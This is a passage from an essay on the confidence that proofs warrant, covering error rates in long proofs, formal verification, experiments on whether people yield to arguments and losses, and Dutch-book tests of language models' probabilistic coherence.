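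Millican's main objection is that reason doesn't oblige anyone to keep assessing their own estimates. The person buying insurance has a use for an estimate of their reliability, and a record of past equations to support it. To improve on that estimate, they would need a record of how accurate their earlier estimates had been. Few people have one, and it is hard to imagine what records they would consult at the level above that. Without new information, another level of assessment gives them no reason to change their mind. Hume left the argument out of his *Enquiry* of 1748, so he may have come to agree.

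### Small errors in a long proof

The failure of the regress leaves Hume's first point intact. Suppose that a proof has 200 steps, that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, and that the errors are independent. The chance that all the steps are sound is

0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82.

For a proof of 700 steps, the chance is slightly less than one half. If the classification of the finite simple groups had only one step on each of its 10,000 pages, the chance would be about 1 in 22,000.

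These are the chances that the whole proof is sound, but a theorem can be true even if its proof is faulty, as happened with Kempe's. If half of all faulty proofs had true conclusions, someone reading the 200-step proof should have a credence of 0.82 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.91 in its theorem.

Checking again also helps. If a second reading would expose nine out of ten faulty steps and it exposes none, the chance of error at each step falls to about 0.01 per cent, and the chance that the whole proof is sound rises to 0.98. Hume observed that a mathematician's confidence grows each time he runs over his proofs, and grows more when his friends approve of them. This makes sense, since a person who rereads their own work tends to miss the same things twice.

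Most people who accept a theorem have not read its proof at all, and know only that it survived review. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.1 in a claim before a purported proof appears. The proof would survive review half the time if the claim were true, and 1 per cent of the time if it were false. By Bayes' theorem, their credence after it survives should be

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85.

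To see why, imagine a thousand such claims. A hundred are true, and 50 of these get a proof that survives checking. The other 900 are false, but 9 of them also get a proof that survives. So 50 of the 59 surviving proofs have true conclusions.

The answer depends heavily on how plausible the claim was to begin with.

| Credence before the proof | Credence after it survives review |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.34 |
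| 0.1 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 |

If someone gave Nelson's claim that arithmetic is inconsistent a credence of 1 in 10,000, one favourable review would have raised that credence only to about 1 in 200. They would have needed far more evidence to believe the claim.

Hobbes could use Hume to argue that he need not be certain of the theorem, because he might have misread a step. But neither he nor nearly two thousand years of earlier readers had found a fault in the proof, so the chance of a misreading excuses only a small doubt, not his view that the theorem is impossible.

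### Why long proofs still convince

Mathematicians are more than 50% confident in a proof of 700 steps. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré said that he was "absolutely incapable of adding without mistakes", yet he was confident of a great deal of mathematics. *Epistemic Phase Transitions in Mathematical Proofs* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020) tries to explain how fallible readers become so sure.

Part of the explanation is that a proof is rarely a single chain of steps. Suppose a mathematician has two independent 100-step arguments for the same conclusion instead of one 200-step argument. At the same error rate, each 100-step argument has about a 9.5 per cent chance of containing a mistake. The chance that both do is 0.095², or about 0.9 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for the 200-step argument.

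Viteri and DeDeo represent a proof as a network in which each claim is linked to the claims it depends on. Their imagined reader starts out mildly inclined to believe each claim, then goes over the proof about ten times, marking claims true or false. If most of a claim's neighbours (the claims linked to it) have the opposite mark, the reader always switches the claim's mark. Otherwise, at an error rate of 1 per cent, the reader switches it half the time if the neighbours are evenly split, one time in a hundred if those that share its mark outnumber the others by one, and about one time in 10,000 if they outnumber them by two. The reader's degree of belief in a claim is the share of the time it is marked true.

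A reader judges a claim by its consequences as well as its premises. Someone who finds a conclusion obviously right becomes more confident of the claims that lead to it. Viteri and DeDeo call this abduction. For example, a proof of 1 + 1 = 2 from a set of axioms makes people trust the axioms, since nobody doubted the sum.

The influence of one claim on another fades with every step along a path between them, but in a richly connected network the number of paths can grow as fast as the influence fades. When the error rate falls below roughly 10 per cent, belief throughout the network can jump to near certainty. This can't happen in a single chain, which has only one path. In an earlier version of the paper, *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, Viteri and DeDeo tested the model on 48 proofs in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean, and on four human-written texts. The table gives some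 results for an error rate of 1 per cent.

| Proof | Claims in the network | Belief in the final theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean theorem, in Coq | 18,230 | Above 0.999 |
| Four colour theorem, in Coq | 12,407 | 0.989 |
| Euclid's geometry, in his own text | 475 | Above 0.999 |
| Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | 142 | 0.941 |
| Spinoza's *Ethics* | 572 | 0.906 |

If the 142 claims in Wiles's proof formed a single chain, the chance that every step was right would be 0.24. Belief in his theorem is lower than in Euclid's partly because an author writing for experts doesn't mention a familiar lemma every time he uses it, which leaves fewer links in the network of claims.

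A reader can also trust intuitions about the conclusion too much. If abduction is much stronger than deduction, doubts about the theorem spread to the axioms, and good axioms can't overcome them. A reader as sure as Hobbes that the theorem was impossible might come to doubt axioms he had no other reason to question.

The model describes how belief might form, and doesn't show that the belief is justified. Two independent arguments do make a conclusion safer, but the imagined reader also becomes more confident of a claim after accepting only one of its two premises, which may prove nothing on its own. Viteri and DeDeo point out that a proof with a fatal error could have many plausible consequences, and readers could become nearly certain of it in the same way. Finding out whether flawed proofs have differently shaped networks would require collecting many of them, and Kempe's would be a good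 place to start.

### How mathematicians treat proofs

Some mathematicians are not fully convinced by proofs they have read, and some are highly convinced by examples or by an expert's word. In *How mathematicians obtain conviction*, Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos therefore argue that it is too simple to say that mathematicians become certain through deduction and not through examples or authority.

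Weber, Mejía-Ramos and Volpe interviewed 16 advanced doctoral students in mathematics for a study published in 2022. According to the abstract on the research index ScienceGate, the students considered several kinds of evidence for a claim and reported how convinced they were. They still had doubts after reading its proof, and used empirical evidence to reduce them. Using such evidence is sensible if the reader might have missed an error in the proof. A false general claim often fails in some small case, so testing a few small cases checks the claim without relying on a correct reading of the proof.

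Mathematicians also agree more about the validity of some arguments than others. Matthew Inglis and colleagues (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a short argument in undergraduate calculus. They disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who accepted it usually didn't change their minds on hearing why others had rejected it. Weber and Czocher asked 94 mathematicians to judge five arguments each, and found consensus on the typical proofs but division over an argument that relied on a computer. The two studies are compatible, because Inglis and colleagues used a single argument, which may not have been typical. But they suggest that a mathematician who finds a proof valid should sometimes allow that an equally competent colleague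 might not.

Peer review doesn't remove this uncertainty. Greiffenhagen, who studied it in mathematics, reports that it "adds a bit of certainty" and that referees sometimes disagree about whether a gap is serious enough to stop an argument from being a proof. A result becomes accepted when other mathematicians use it for years without running into trouble. Hume said much the same about "the universal assent and applauses of the learned world".

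Even if certainty takes that long, a careful reader may be justified in believing a theorem sooner. De Toffoli (2021), in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, thinks that justified belief shouldn't require a genuine proof, because diligent mathematicians sometimes go wrong through no fault of their own. On her view, someone who studied Kempe's argument closely in 1885 could have been justified in believing that four colours were enough, even though no proof yet existed. A credence of 0.9 would have been reasonable then, as would lowering it in 1890.

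### What a computer check leaves open

A formal proof removes nearly all doubt about the steps, since a machine has checked every one. The machine or its software could be faulty, but people can run the proof again on other machines. It is much harder to check that the formal statement means what its author intended.

*A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) describes an early attempt to formalise quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about prime numbers, in the proof checker Isabelle. The checker accepted the proof, but no number satisfied the faulty definition of "prime". The theorem was therefore trivially true, since anything is true of all the members of an empty set.

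A reader who trusts Lean can skip the proof, but must still understand the statement and every definition it depends on. Mathematicians test definitions much as programmers test software, for example by checking that 7 counts as prime and 8 doesn't. Sidharth Hariharan, a leader of one large formalisation project, told DeDeo and Duede that such testing is "certainly not foolproof", and that some mistakes appear only when someone tries something very strange or very deep. Each successful test is evidence that a definition is right, but no number of tests proves it.

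Suppose a mathematician has a credence of 0.1 in a claim, and Lean then accepts a proof of a formal version. She is 98 per cent sure that the formal version says what she meant. If it does, the claim is true, and if it doesn't, she is back at 0.1. Her credence should be

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.982.

Here all her remaining doubt is about the translation. She could reread the formal proof a hundred times without reducing it.

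A formal proof may also fail to vindicate the informal argument that people wanted to check. DeDeo and Duede give a faulty version of Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime. It multiplies all the numbers up to N, adds 1, and infers that the result is prime because no number from 2 to N divides it. That doesn't follow. If N is 5, the result is

1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 + 1 = 121 = 11 × 11.

Lean's library contains correct proofs of the theorem, but they don't fix this proof. To learn whether a particular argument works, someone has to compare it with the formal proof. Having more intermediate statements helps with that comparison. One informal paper with 17 labelled results became a Lean project with at least 910 declarations, which gave readers many more places to compare the two.

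### Does correctness make a proof valuable?

Azzouni used to think that an informal proof indicates a formal one. This is a version of what philosophers call the Standard View, that an informal proof justifies its theorem because there is a corresponding formal proof. The logician Jeremy Avigad defends the view, though he doesn't think readers need to have a formal proof in mind.

Weatherall and Wolfson argue that this sort of correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to have epistemic value, by which they mean that it can do what mathematicians want proofs to do. It isn't sufficient because a correct proof can establish something that interests nobody. To show that it isn't necessary, they point to Poincaré, who founded algebraic topology in 1895 with a paper so full of errors that he wrote five supplements to it. One of his false claims was that a certain algebraic test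 always identifies a three-dimensional sphere. He later found a counterexample, which led him to the question now called the Poincaré conjecture. Four mathematicians have been awarded Fields Medals for work on that question and related ones, though one of them declined his.

They also think the Standard View reverses the relation between logic and mathematics. Logicians designed formal systems to fit the arguments that mathematicians already accepted. They suggest that calling an argument wrong because nobody can formalise it is like calling Mercury's orbit wrong because it departs from the one Newton's theory predicts.

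Poincaré's mistakes show that a wrong argument can do more for mathematics than many right ones, but that is no reason to be surer of its conclusion, and Weatherall and Wolfson agree that a wrong argument can't justify a belief by itself. The remaining dispute is about where a mathematician's confidence comes from. Weatherall and Wolfson say it comes from a long process of looking for counterexamples, trying out known techniques and connecting the result to other areas. The behaviour of the doctoral students who went on testing a claim after reading its proof supports this view. But formal proofs are becoming part of that process, and for a long argument that few people can read, a computer check may be the best evidence available.

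### Certainty before understanding

In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's proof of a theorem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The proof shows that in three dimensions, under a smooth outside force, a solution can break down after a finite time. OpenAI also released a version in Lean. In *The Wandering Must Continue*, Park (2026) uses this result to argue that people can have every reason to trust a formal proof without a clear account of why the theorem holds or what else it implies. He adds that deciding whether the formal statement captures the intended problem takes human judgement. This matters here because the theorem assumes an outside force and doesn't by itself imply that a fluid can break down in this way without one.

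Mathematicians faced something similar in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, recalls that anyone could rerun the computer's calculations but nobody could realistically read through them all. The American mathematician William Thurston thought the controversy arose because mathematicians wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem.

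By contrast, mathematicians already understood Maryna Viazovska's proof of a theorem about packing equal balls in eight dimensions when the AI tools of a company called Math, Inc. finished a Lean version in February 2026. DeDeo and Duede quote Avigad's comment that the formal proof was, on its own, "close to worthless", because nobody had doubted the result. A perfect check can raise a credence of 0.999 by at most 0.001. People had joined the formalization project to understand the mathematics better and to build a library for later work.

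By the same reasoning, a formal proof of a theorem that was in serious doubt is very valuable, even before anyone understands it. So Weatherall and Wolfson's low opinion of proofs that nobody understands seems too harsh in the case of Navier–Stokes. Someone who was trying to prove that solutions never break down under smooth forces now knows to stop, but would learn much more from seeing how the breakdown happens. Enayat describes the philosopher Yehuda Rav's imaginary machine that can determine whether any mathematical claim is true. Rav thought it would be a disaster for mathematics, because people learn new methods and find connections between fields by working on proofs.

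Understanding can also make people more certain. Park uses the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 to illustrate the difference between verifying a result and understanding it, and the same trick works for the numbers up to 1,000. Adding them by hand takes 999 additions. With a 0.1 per cent chance of a mistake in each, the chance of making none is only about 0.37. But 1 and 1,000 make 1,001, and so do 2 and 999, and so on through 500 pairs. The total is

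500 × 1,001 = 500,500.

Pairing the numbers explains why the sum has to be 500,500, and it leaves far fewer places to go wrong. Someone who has seen the pairs can use them to check the long addition, and would quickly notice if a computer had added the wrong thousand numbers, even if it had added them correctly.

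## Do people and language models yield to proofs and losses?

In Aubrey's story, a proof convinced Hobbes of something he had just sworn was impossible. Psychologists and economists have tested how often arguments and losses change people's minds. People also give way to authority, embarrassment and fatigue, so counting those who change their minds doesn't show that they responded to a good reason. An experiment can show more if it also tests whether people resist a bad argument or a pointless rule.

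### Valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, made this comparison with students at Plymouth Polytechnic. The students had to decide whether a conclusion followed from some statements, assuming that the statements were true. One of the arguments was:

- No addictive things are inexpensive.
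- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
- Therefore, some cigarettes are not addictive.

The argument is valid, because if the first premise is true, the inexpensive cigarettes can't be addictive. But few people believe the conclusion. "Some addictive things are not cigarettes" is much easier to believe, but it doesn't follow from the same premises. The premises could be true even if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette.

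The table gives the share of conclusions that the students accepted in each of three experiments.

| Argument | 24 students | 64 students | 32 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

The students accepted only about half of the valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions, but they accepted these 38 to 49 percentage points more often than invalid ones. Validity mattered less when they already agreed with the conclusion, and in the first experiment it then made no difference. Perhaps people check an argument's logic mainly when they dislike its conclusion, which is one of the explanations Evans and colleagues consider.

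In the second experiment, 48 of the students explained their reasoning aloud. When given a valid argument for an unbelievable conclusion, 24 of the 25 who mentioned both premises accepted it, compared with 5 of the 23 who didn't. This suggests that students who paid attention to the argument usually accepted it. However, some may have cited the premises to justify an answer they had already chosen. The difference was also smaller in the third experiment (22 of 33 answers compared with 12 of 31).

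The students who refused made a mistake about logic, and their disbelief in the conclusion probably helped to cause it. They said that the conclusion didn't follow, whereas the Tortoise granted that it had to be true if the premises were. They also weren't rejecting a premise, as Elizabeth's neighbour did, because the instructions told them to assume that the premises were true. The conclusions weren't very hard to believe, since other people rated them on average only about a point below the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7. A reader as sure as Hobbes that a conclusion is impossible might be even more likely to miss a valid step.

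### Arguments for an axiom

A person can also resist an argument by rejecting one of its premises. Savage's theory of rational choice includes an independence axiom, under which a case where two options give the same result should not affect the choice between them. The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people break this rule. Each option pays a prize that depends on which of 100 tickets someone draws.

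| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because A guarantees a million, but prefer D to C. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so under the axiom they should not affect either choice. On the other 11 tickets, A is identical to C and B to D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D. Savage himself violated the axiom when Allais put such choices to him in 1952. He later changed his answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error", though Allais thought there had been no error.

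To test whether other people would side with Savage or Allais, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people hypothetical choices of this kind in "Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?" (1974). Those who broke the axiom then read the case for obeying it, and those who obeyed it read Allais's case for breaking it. When everyone chose again, breaking the axiom was still the most common response.

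Researchers at the University of Osnabrück have since repeated the test with 147 people and smaller prizes, which they actually paid. At first 60 people broke the axiom, and 32 of them obeyed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who obeyed it at first, 33 broke it after reading Allais's argument, 31 of them in the way he recommended. So although Savage's argument persuaded more than half of its readers, the number of people breaking the axiom only rose from 60 to 61.

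Some people may have switched just to please the experimenter. But if everyone had just followed the advice on the screen, the two arguments should have been equally persuasive, and Savage's did better (53 per cent against 36). Before the arguments, people who broke the axiom were about as likely to choose B and C as A and D. Afterwards, 50 people chose A and D, as Allais would, and only 11 chose B and C. Most of the people who had first chosen B and C abandoned that pattern, which nobody had given them a reason to choose.

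This looks like a response to reasons, though the reasons don't amount to a proof. The independence axiom is an assumption, so people who reject it, like people who doubt the parallel postulate, haven't rejected a valid inference. But their persistence doesn't show that they are right, since some of them may not have understood the case for the axiom.

### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people whether they accepted an axiom before showing them any choices that might conflict with it. Participants could let a rule choose lotteries for them. For example, if they chose lottery A over B and B over C, the transitivity rule would choose A over C for them. Each of the six standard axioms also had a "control" version that did the opposite, so the control version of transitivity would choose C over A.

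Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants wanted to follow the standard axioms about 85 per cent of the time and the control rules only about 10 per cent. According to the online appendix, 60 per cent selected all six standard axioms. The participants then chose between lotteries, and those who had endorsed an axiom broke it about as often as those who hadn't.

When the experimenters pointed out the conflicts, participants could change their choices, give up the axiom, do some of both, or leave the conflict alone. They changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47 per cent of cases, gave up the axiom in 13 per cent, and left the conflict alone in just over a third. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that breaking an axiom is often a mistake by the person's own standards. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, found something similar when they showed 596 Cornell students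 inconsistencies in the students' hypothetical retirement investments. The students' revised choices fitted almost all of the axioms better.

The figure of 47 per cent doesn't by itself show that people felt bound by the axioms, because they might tidy up any inconsistency that an experimenter points out. If they revised their choices just as readily to fit a silly control rule, the revisions would show only a liking for consistency. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one axiom at a time. They found that people revised their choices more readily for the standard axiom than for the control rule in only two cases: transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that removing an option you didn't choose shouldn't change your choice. They found no such evidence for Savage's independence axiom, which fits what happened in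 Osnabrück.

Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people, and it confirmed the original findings with smaller effects. Their negative results are less secure because, on average, only about 12 of the original 110 participants had selected each control rule, which leaves few people to compare when the axioms are taken separately. Bayle and colleagues also suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more complicated axioms even when shown them.

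*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts asking people whether they endorse an axiom in the abstract with confronting them directly about their own choices. People who endorse an axiom this way accept a premise before they have seen where it leads. Those who later gave up the axiom reversed the argument, as Moore did with Hume's principles. Those who kept both the axiom and the choice look more like Hobbes, although some may have thought of the axiom as a good rule with exceptions.

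### Trading against inconsistent people

Some people's choices conflict with the prices they name. Suppose a safe bet offers a 90 per cent chance of $5, and a long shot offers a 30 per cent chance of $16. Many people prefer the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Economists call this a preference reversal.

Suppose a woman prefers the safe bet to the long shot but values the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $6. A trader sells her the long shot for $6, swaps it for the safe bet, and then buys the safe bet from her for $4. She again has no bets, but she is $2 poorer. The trader can repeat this until she changes her mind or runs out of money.

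In "The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings" (1990), Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu made people with reversed preferences lose money through a series of trades. Most of the reversals disappeared after a few rounds. Repeated losses were more effective than arguments had been in the tests of Savage's axiom, though the inconsistency was also easier to see.

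The result supports the gambler's claim that people respond to losses, but it doesn't show why. They may have realised that their preferences made no sense, or learned to avoid a trade that kept costing them money. Researchers could test this by making another group lose money for having consistent preferences. If those people gave up their preferences just as quickly, the losses would be working like the threats of the engineer's employer. The woman also can't tell from the trader's profit whether to lower her price for the long shot or start choosing it over the safe bet.

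Losing money doesn't reliably make people more consistent either. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer reported in 2009 that experience in experimental markets removed some anomalies in people's choices and created others.

### Arbitrage in prediction markets

On a prediction market, people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. If exactly one of several candidates must win an election, one share in each is certain to pay $1 in total, so anyone who can buy the whole set for less makes a sure profit. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), by Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, estimates that traders made about $40 million from such opportunities on Polymarket, a large prediction market. People who exploit inconsistent prices, as Lewis's "sneaky Dutchmen" do, are evidently not so rare where prices are public.

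However, such profits don't show that any individual is incoherent. Suppose one seller has a credence of 0.45 that a bill will pass, and sells a "yes" share for 48 cents. Another has a credence of 0.55 that it will pass, and so 0.45 that it won't, and sells a "no" share for 49 cents. Each seller's credences are coherent, and each expects to make a profit. A trader who buys both shares pays 97 cents and collects $1 whether or not the bill passes. The sellers are certain to lose 3 cents between them, but only because they disagree.

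Arbitrage can still make the prices more consistent, since buying both shares tends to push their prices up. This can happen without either seller finding a fault in their own beliefs.

### Betting against language models

A bookie who bets against a language model can get every price from that model. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Isaiah Andrews and Suproteem Sarkar asked 15 models to forecast stock returns. For each of 100 stock-date pairs, a model received the previous 60 daily returns and gave probabilities for 14 claims about the next day's return. It judged each claim in a separate session, with no record of its other answers.

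They measured returns in units of the stock's recent standard deviation, so that a return of 1 is a typical daily gain. In one case, a model gave these probabilities:

| Next day's return | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least −1 but less than 0 | 0.4000 |
| At least 0 but less than 1 | 0.3833 |
| At least −1 but less than 1 | 0.8167 |

The third range consists of the two narrower ones, so its probability should be 0.4000 + 0.3833 = 0.7833. A bookie can buy $1 bets on the two narrower ranges from the model for a total of 78.33 cents and sell the model a $1 bet on the third for 81.67 cents. If the return falls in the third range, he collects $1 and pays out $1. Otherwise no bet pays. He keeps 3.34 cents either way, or about 1.1 cents for each of the three dollars staked.

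Andrews and Sarkar measured the bookie's largest guaranteed profit per dollar. The average ranged from 0.2067 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 19.94 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding the answers to four decimal places could account for at most 0.005 cents.

Accuracy varied much less, with average squared error ranging from 0.1966 to 0.2157. But the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation was 0.9143, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models identically. This doesn't show that making a model more coherent would make it more accurate, since a more capable model might do better on both. Some of the models may also have seen the actual returns in training, which would make their accuracy look better than it was.

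Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B less coherent. Telling it "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" increased the bookie's profit, and a user's optimism about the stock increased it much more. The model gave the same answer all five times to 95 per cent of the questions, so random variation explains little of the incoherence. Nearly all of the incoherence disappeared when the model received all 14 questions in one query, although nobody had argued with it or shown it a losing bet. This resembles Hacking's example of someone who had never considered two beliefs together.

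Letting a model reason before it answers can also help. *From Prompts to Posteriors* reports that language models generally broke Bayes' rule when updating their probabilities on new evidence. Models that could reason at length and run code did far better, and could closely approximate answers that have no exact formula.

### Training against a bookie

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using the bookie's best guaranteed profit as a penalty in training. Developers could ask a model about many related events and adjust it to reduce that profit. They wouldn't need to know which events had happened, since the profit is guaranteed whatever happens.

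*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* gives one reason why ordinary training might leave a model open to exploitation by a bookie. Suppose half the writers in a model's training data assert a claim and half deny it. Of those who assert it, 60 per cent write formally, compared with 40 per cent of those who deny it. A model that imitates this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.6 when the question is formal and 0.4 when it is informal. A bookie can then buy a $1 bet on the claim for 40 cents by asking informally, and sell the same bet back for 60 cents by asking formally. Training on more such text wouldn't help, because the model already imitates it perfectly.

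The paper also tests a version of the training on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. The bookie's bets exploited conflicts between a claim and its negation, and between two ways of asking the same question. On claims and negations that the model hadn't seen in training, the bookie typically made 33 cents per dollar after ordinary training on facts, and 0.3 cents after training that also penalised the bookie's profit.

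But two of the four training runs went wrong. Some of the model's answers had moved to 0.5 whatever the question, which is coherent but uninformative. Others were extreme and consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth.

A second experiment added a penalty for inaccurate answers to questions with known answers. Over ten runs, the typical profit fell to 0.15 cents per dollar, and the model answered 84.8 per cent of factual questions correctly, compared with 83.2 per cent after ordinary training. Two of the ten runs still failed a stability test. The bets seem to have made the answers agree with each other, while the known facts helped keep them from agreeing on something false or uninformative.

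A low incoherence score can also be misleading in a model that has had no such training. A larger model from the same family, with 7 billion parameters, showed almost no incoherence when questions were worded the same way. But it was nearly certain of most of its answers, so its low score may have reflected overconfidence more than good judgement. When the wording changed, it gave conflicting answers about which of two mountains was higher, although it was consistent about capital cities.

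The same problem arises when a model changes its probabilities over time. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's current forecast with the average forecast it expects to make after seeing new data. Suppose a model gives a team a 60 per cent chance of winning, but expects its forecast to average 50 per cent once it has seen the line-up. By the paper's formula, a bookie could be certain of winning up to 0.1/1.1, or about 9 per cent, of the model's starting money. Making the two forecasts agree would prevent this, but both could still be far too high. Reason and colleagues found that how much such conflicts mattered in practice depended mainly on the model's accuracy.

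Andrews and Sarkar give the more extreme example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 per cent. No bookie could make a Dutch book against this forecaster, though almost anyone could make money by betting that it was wrong.
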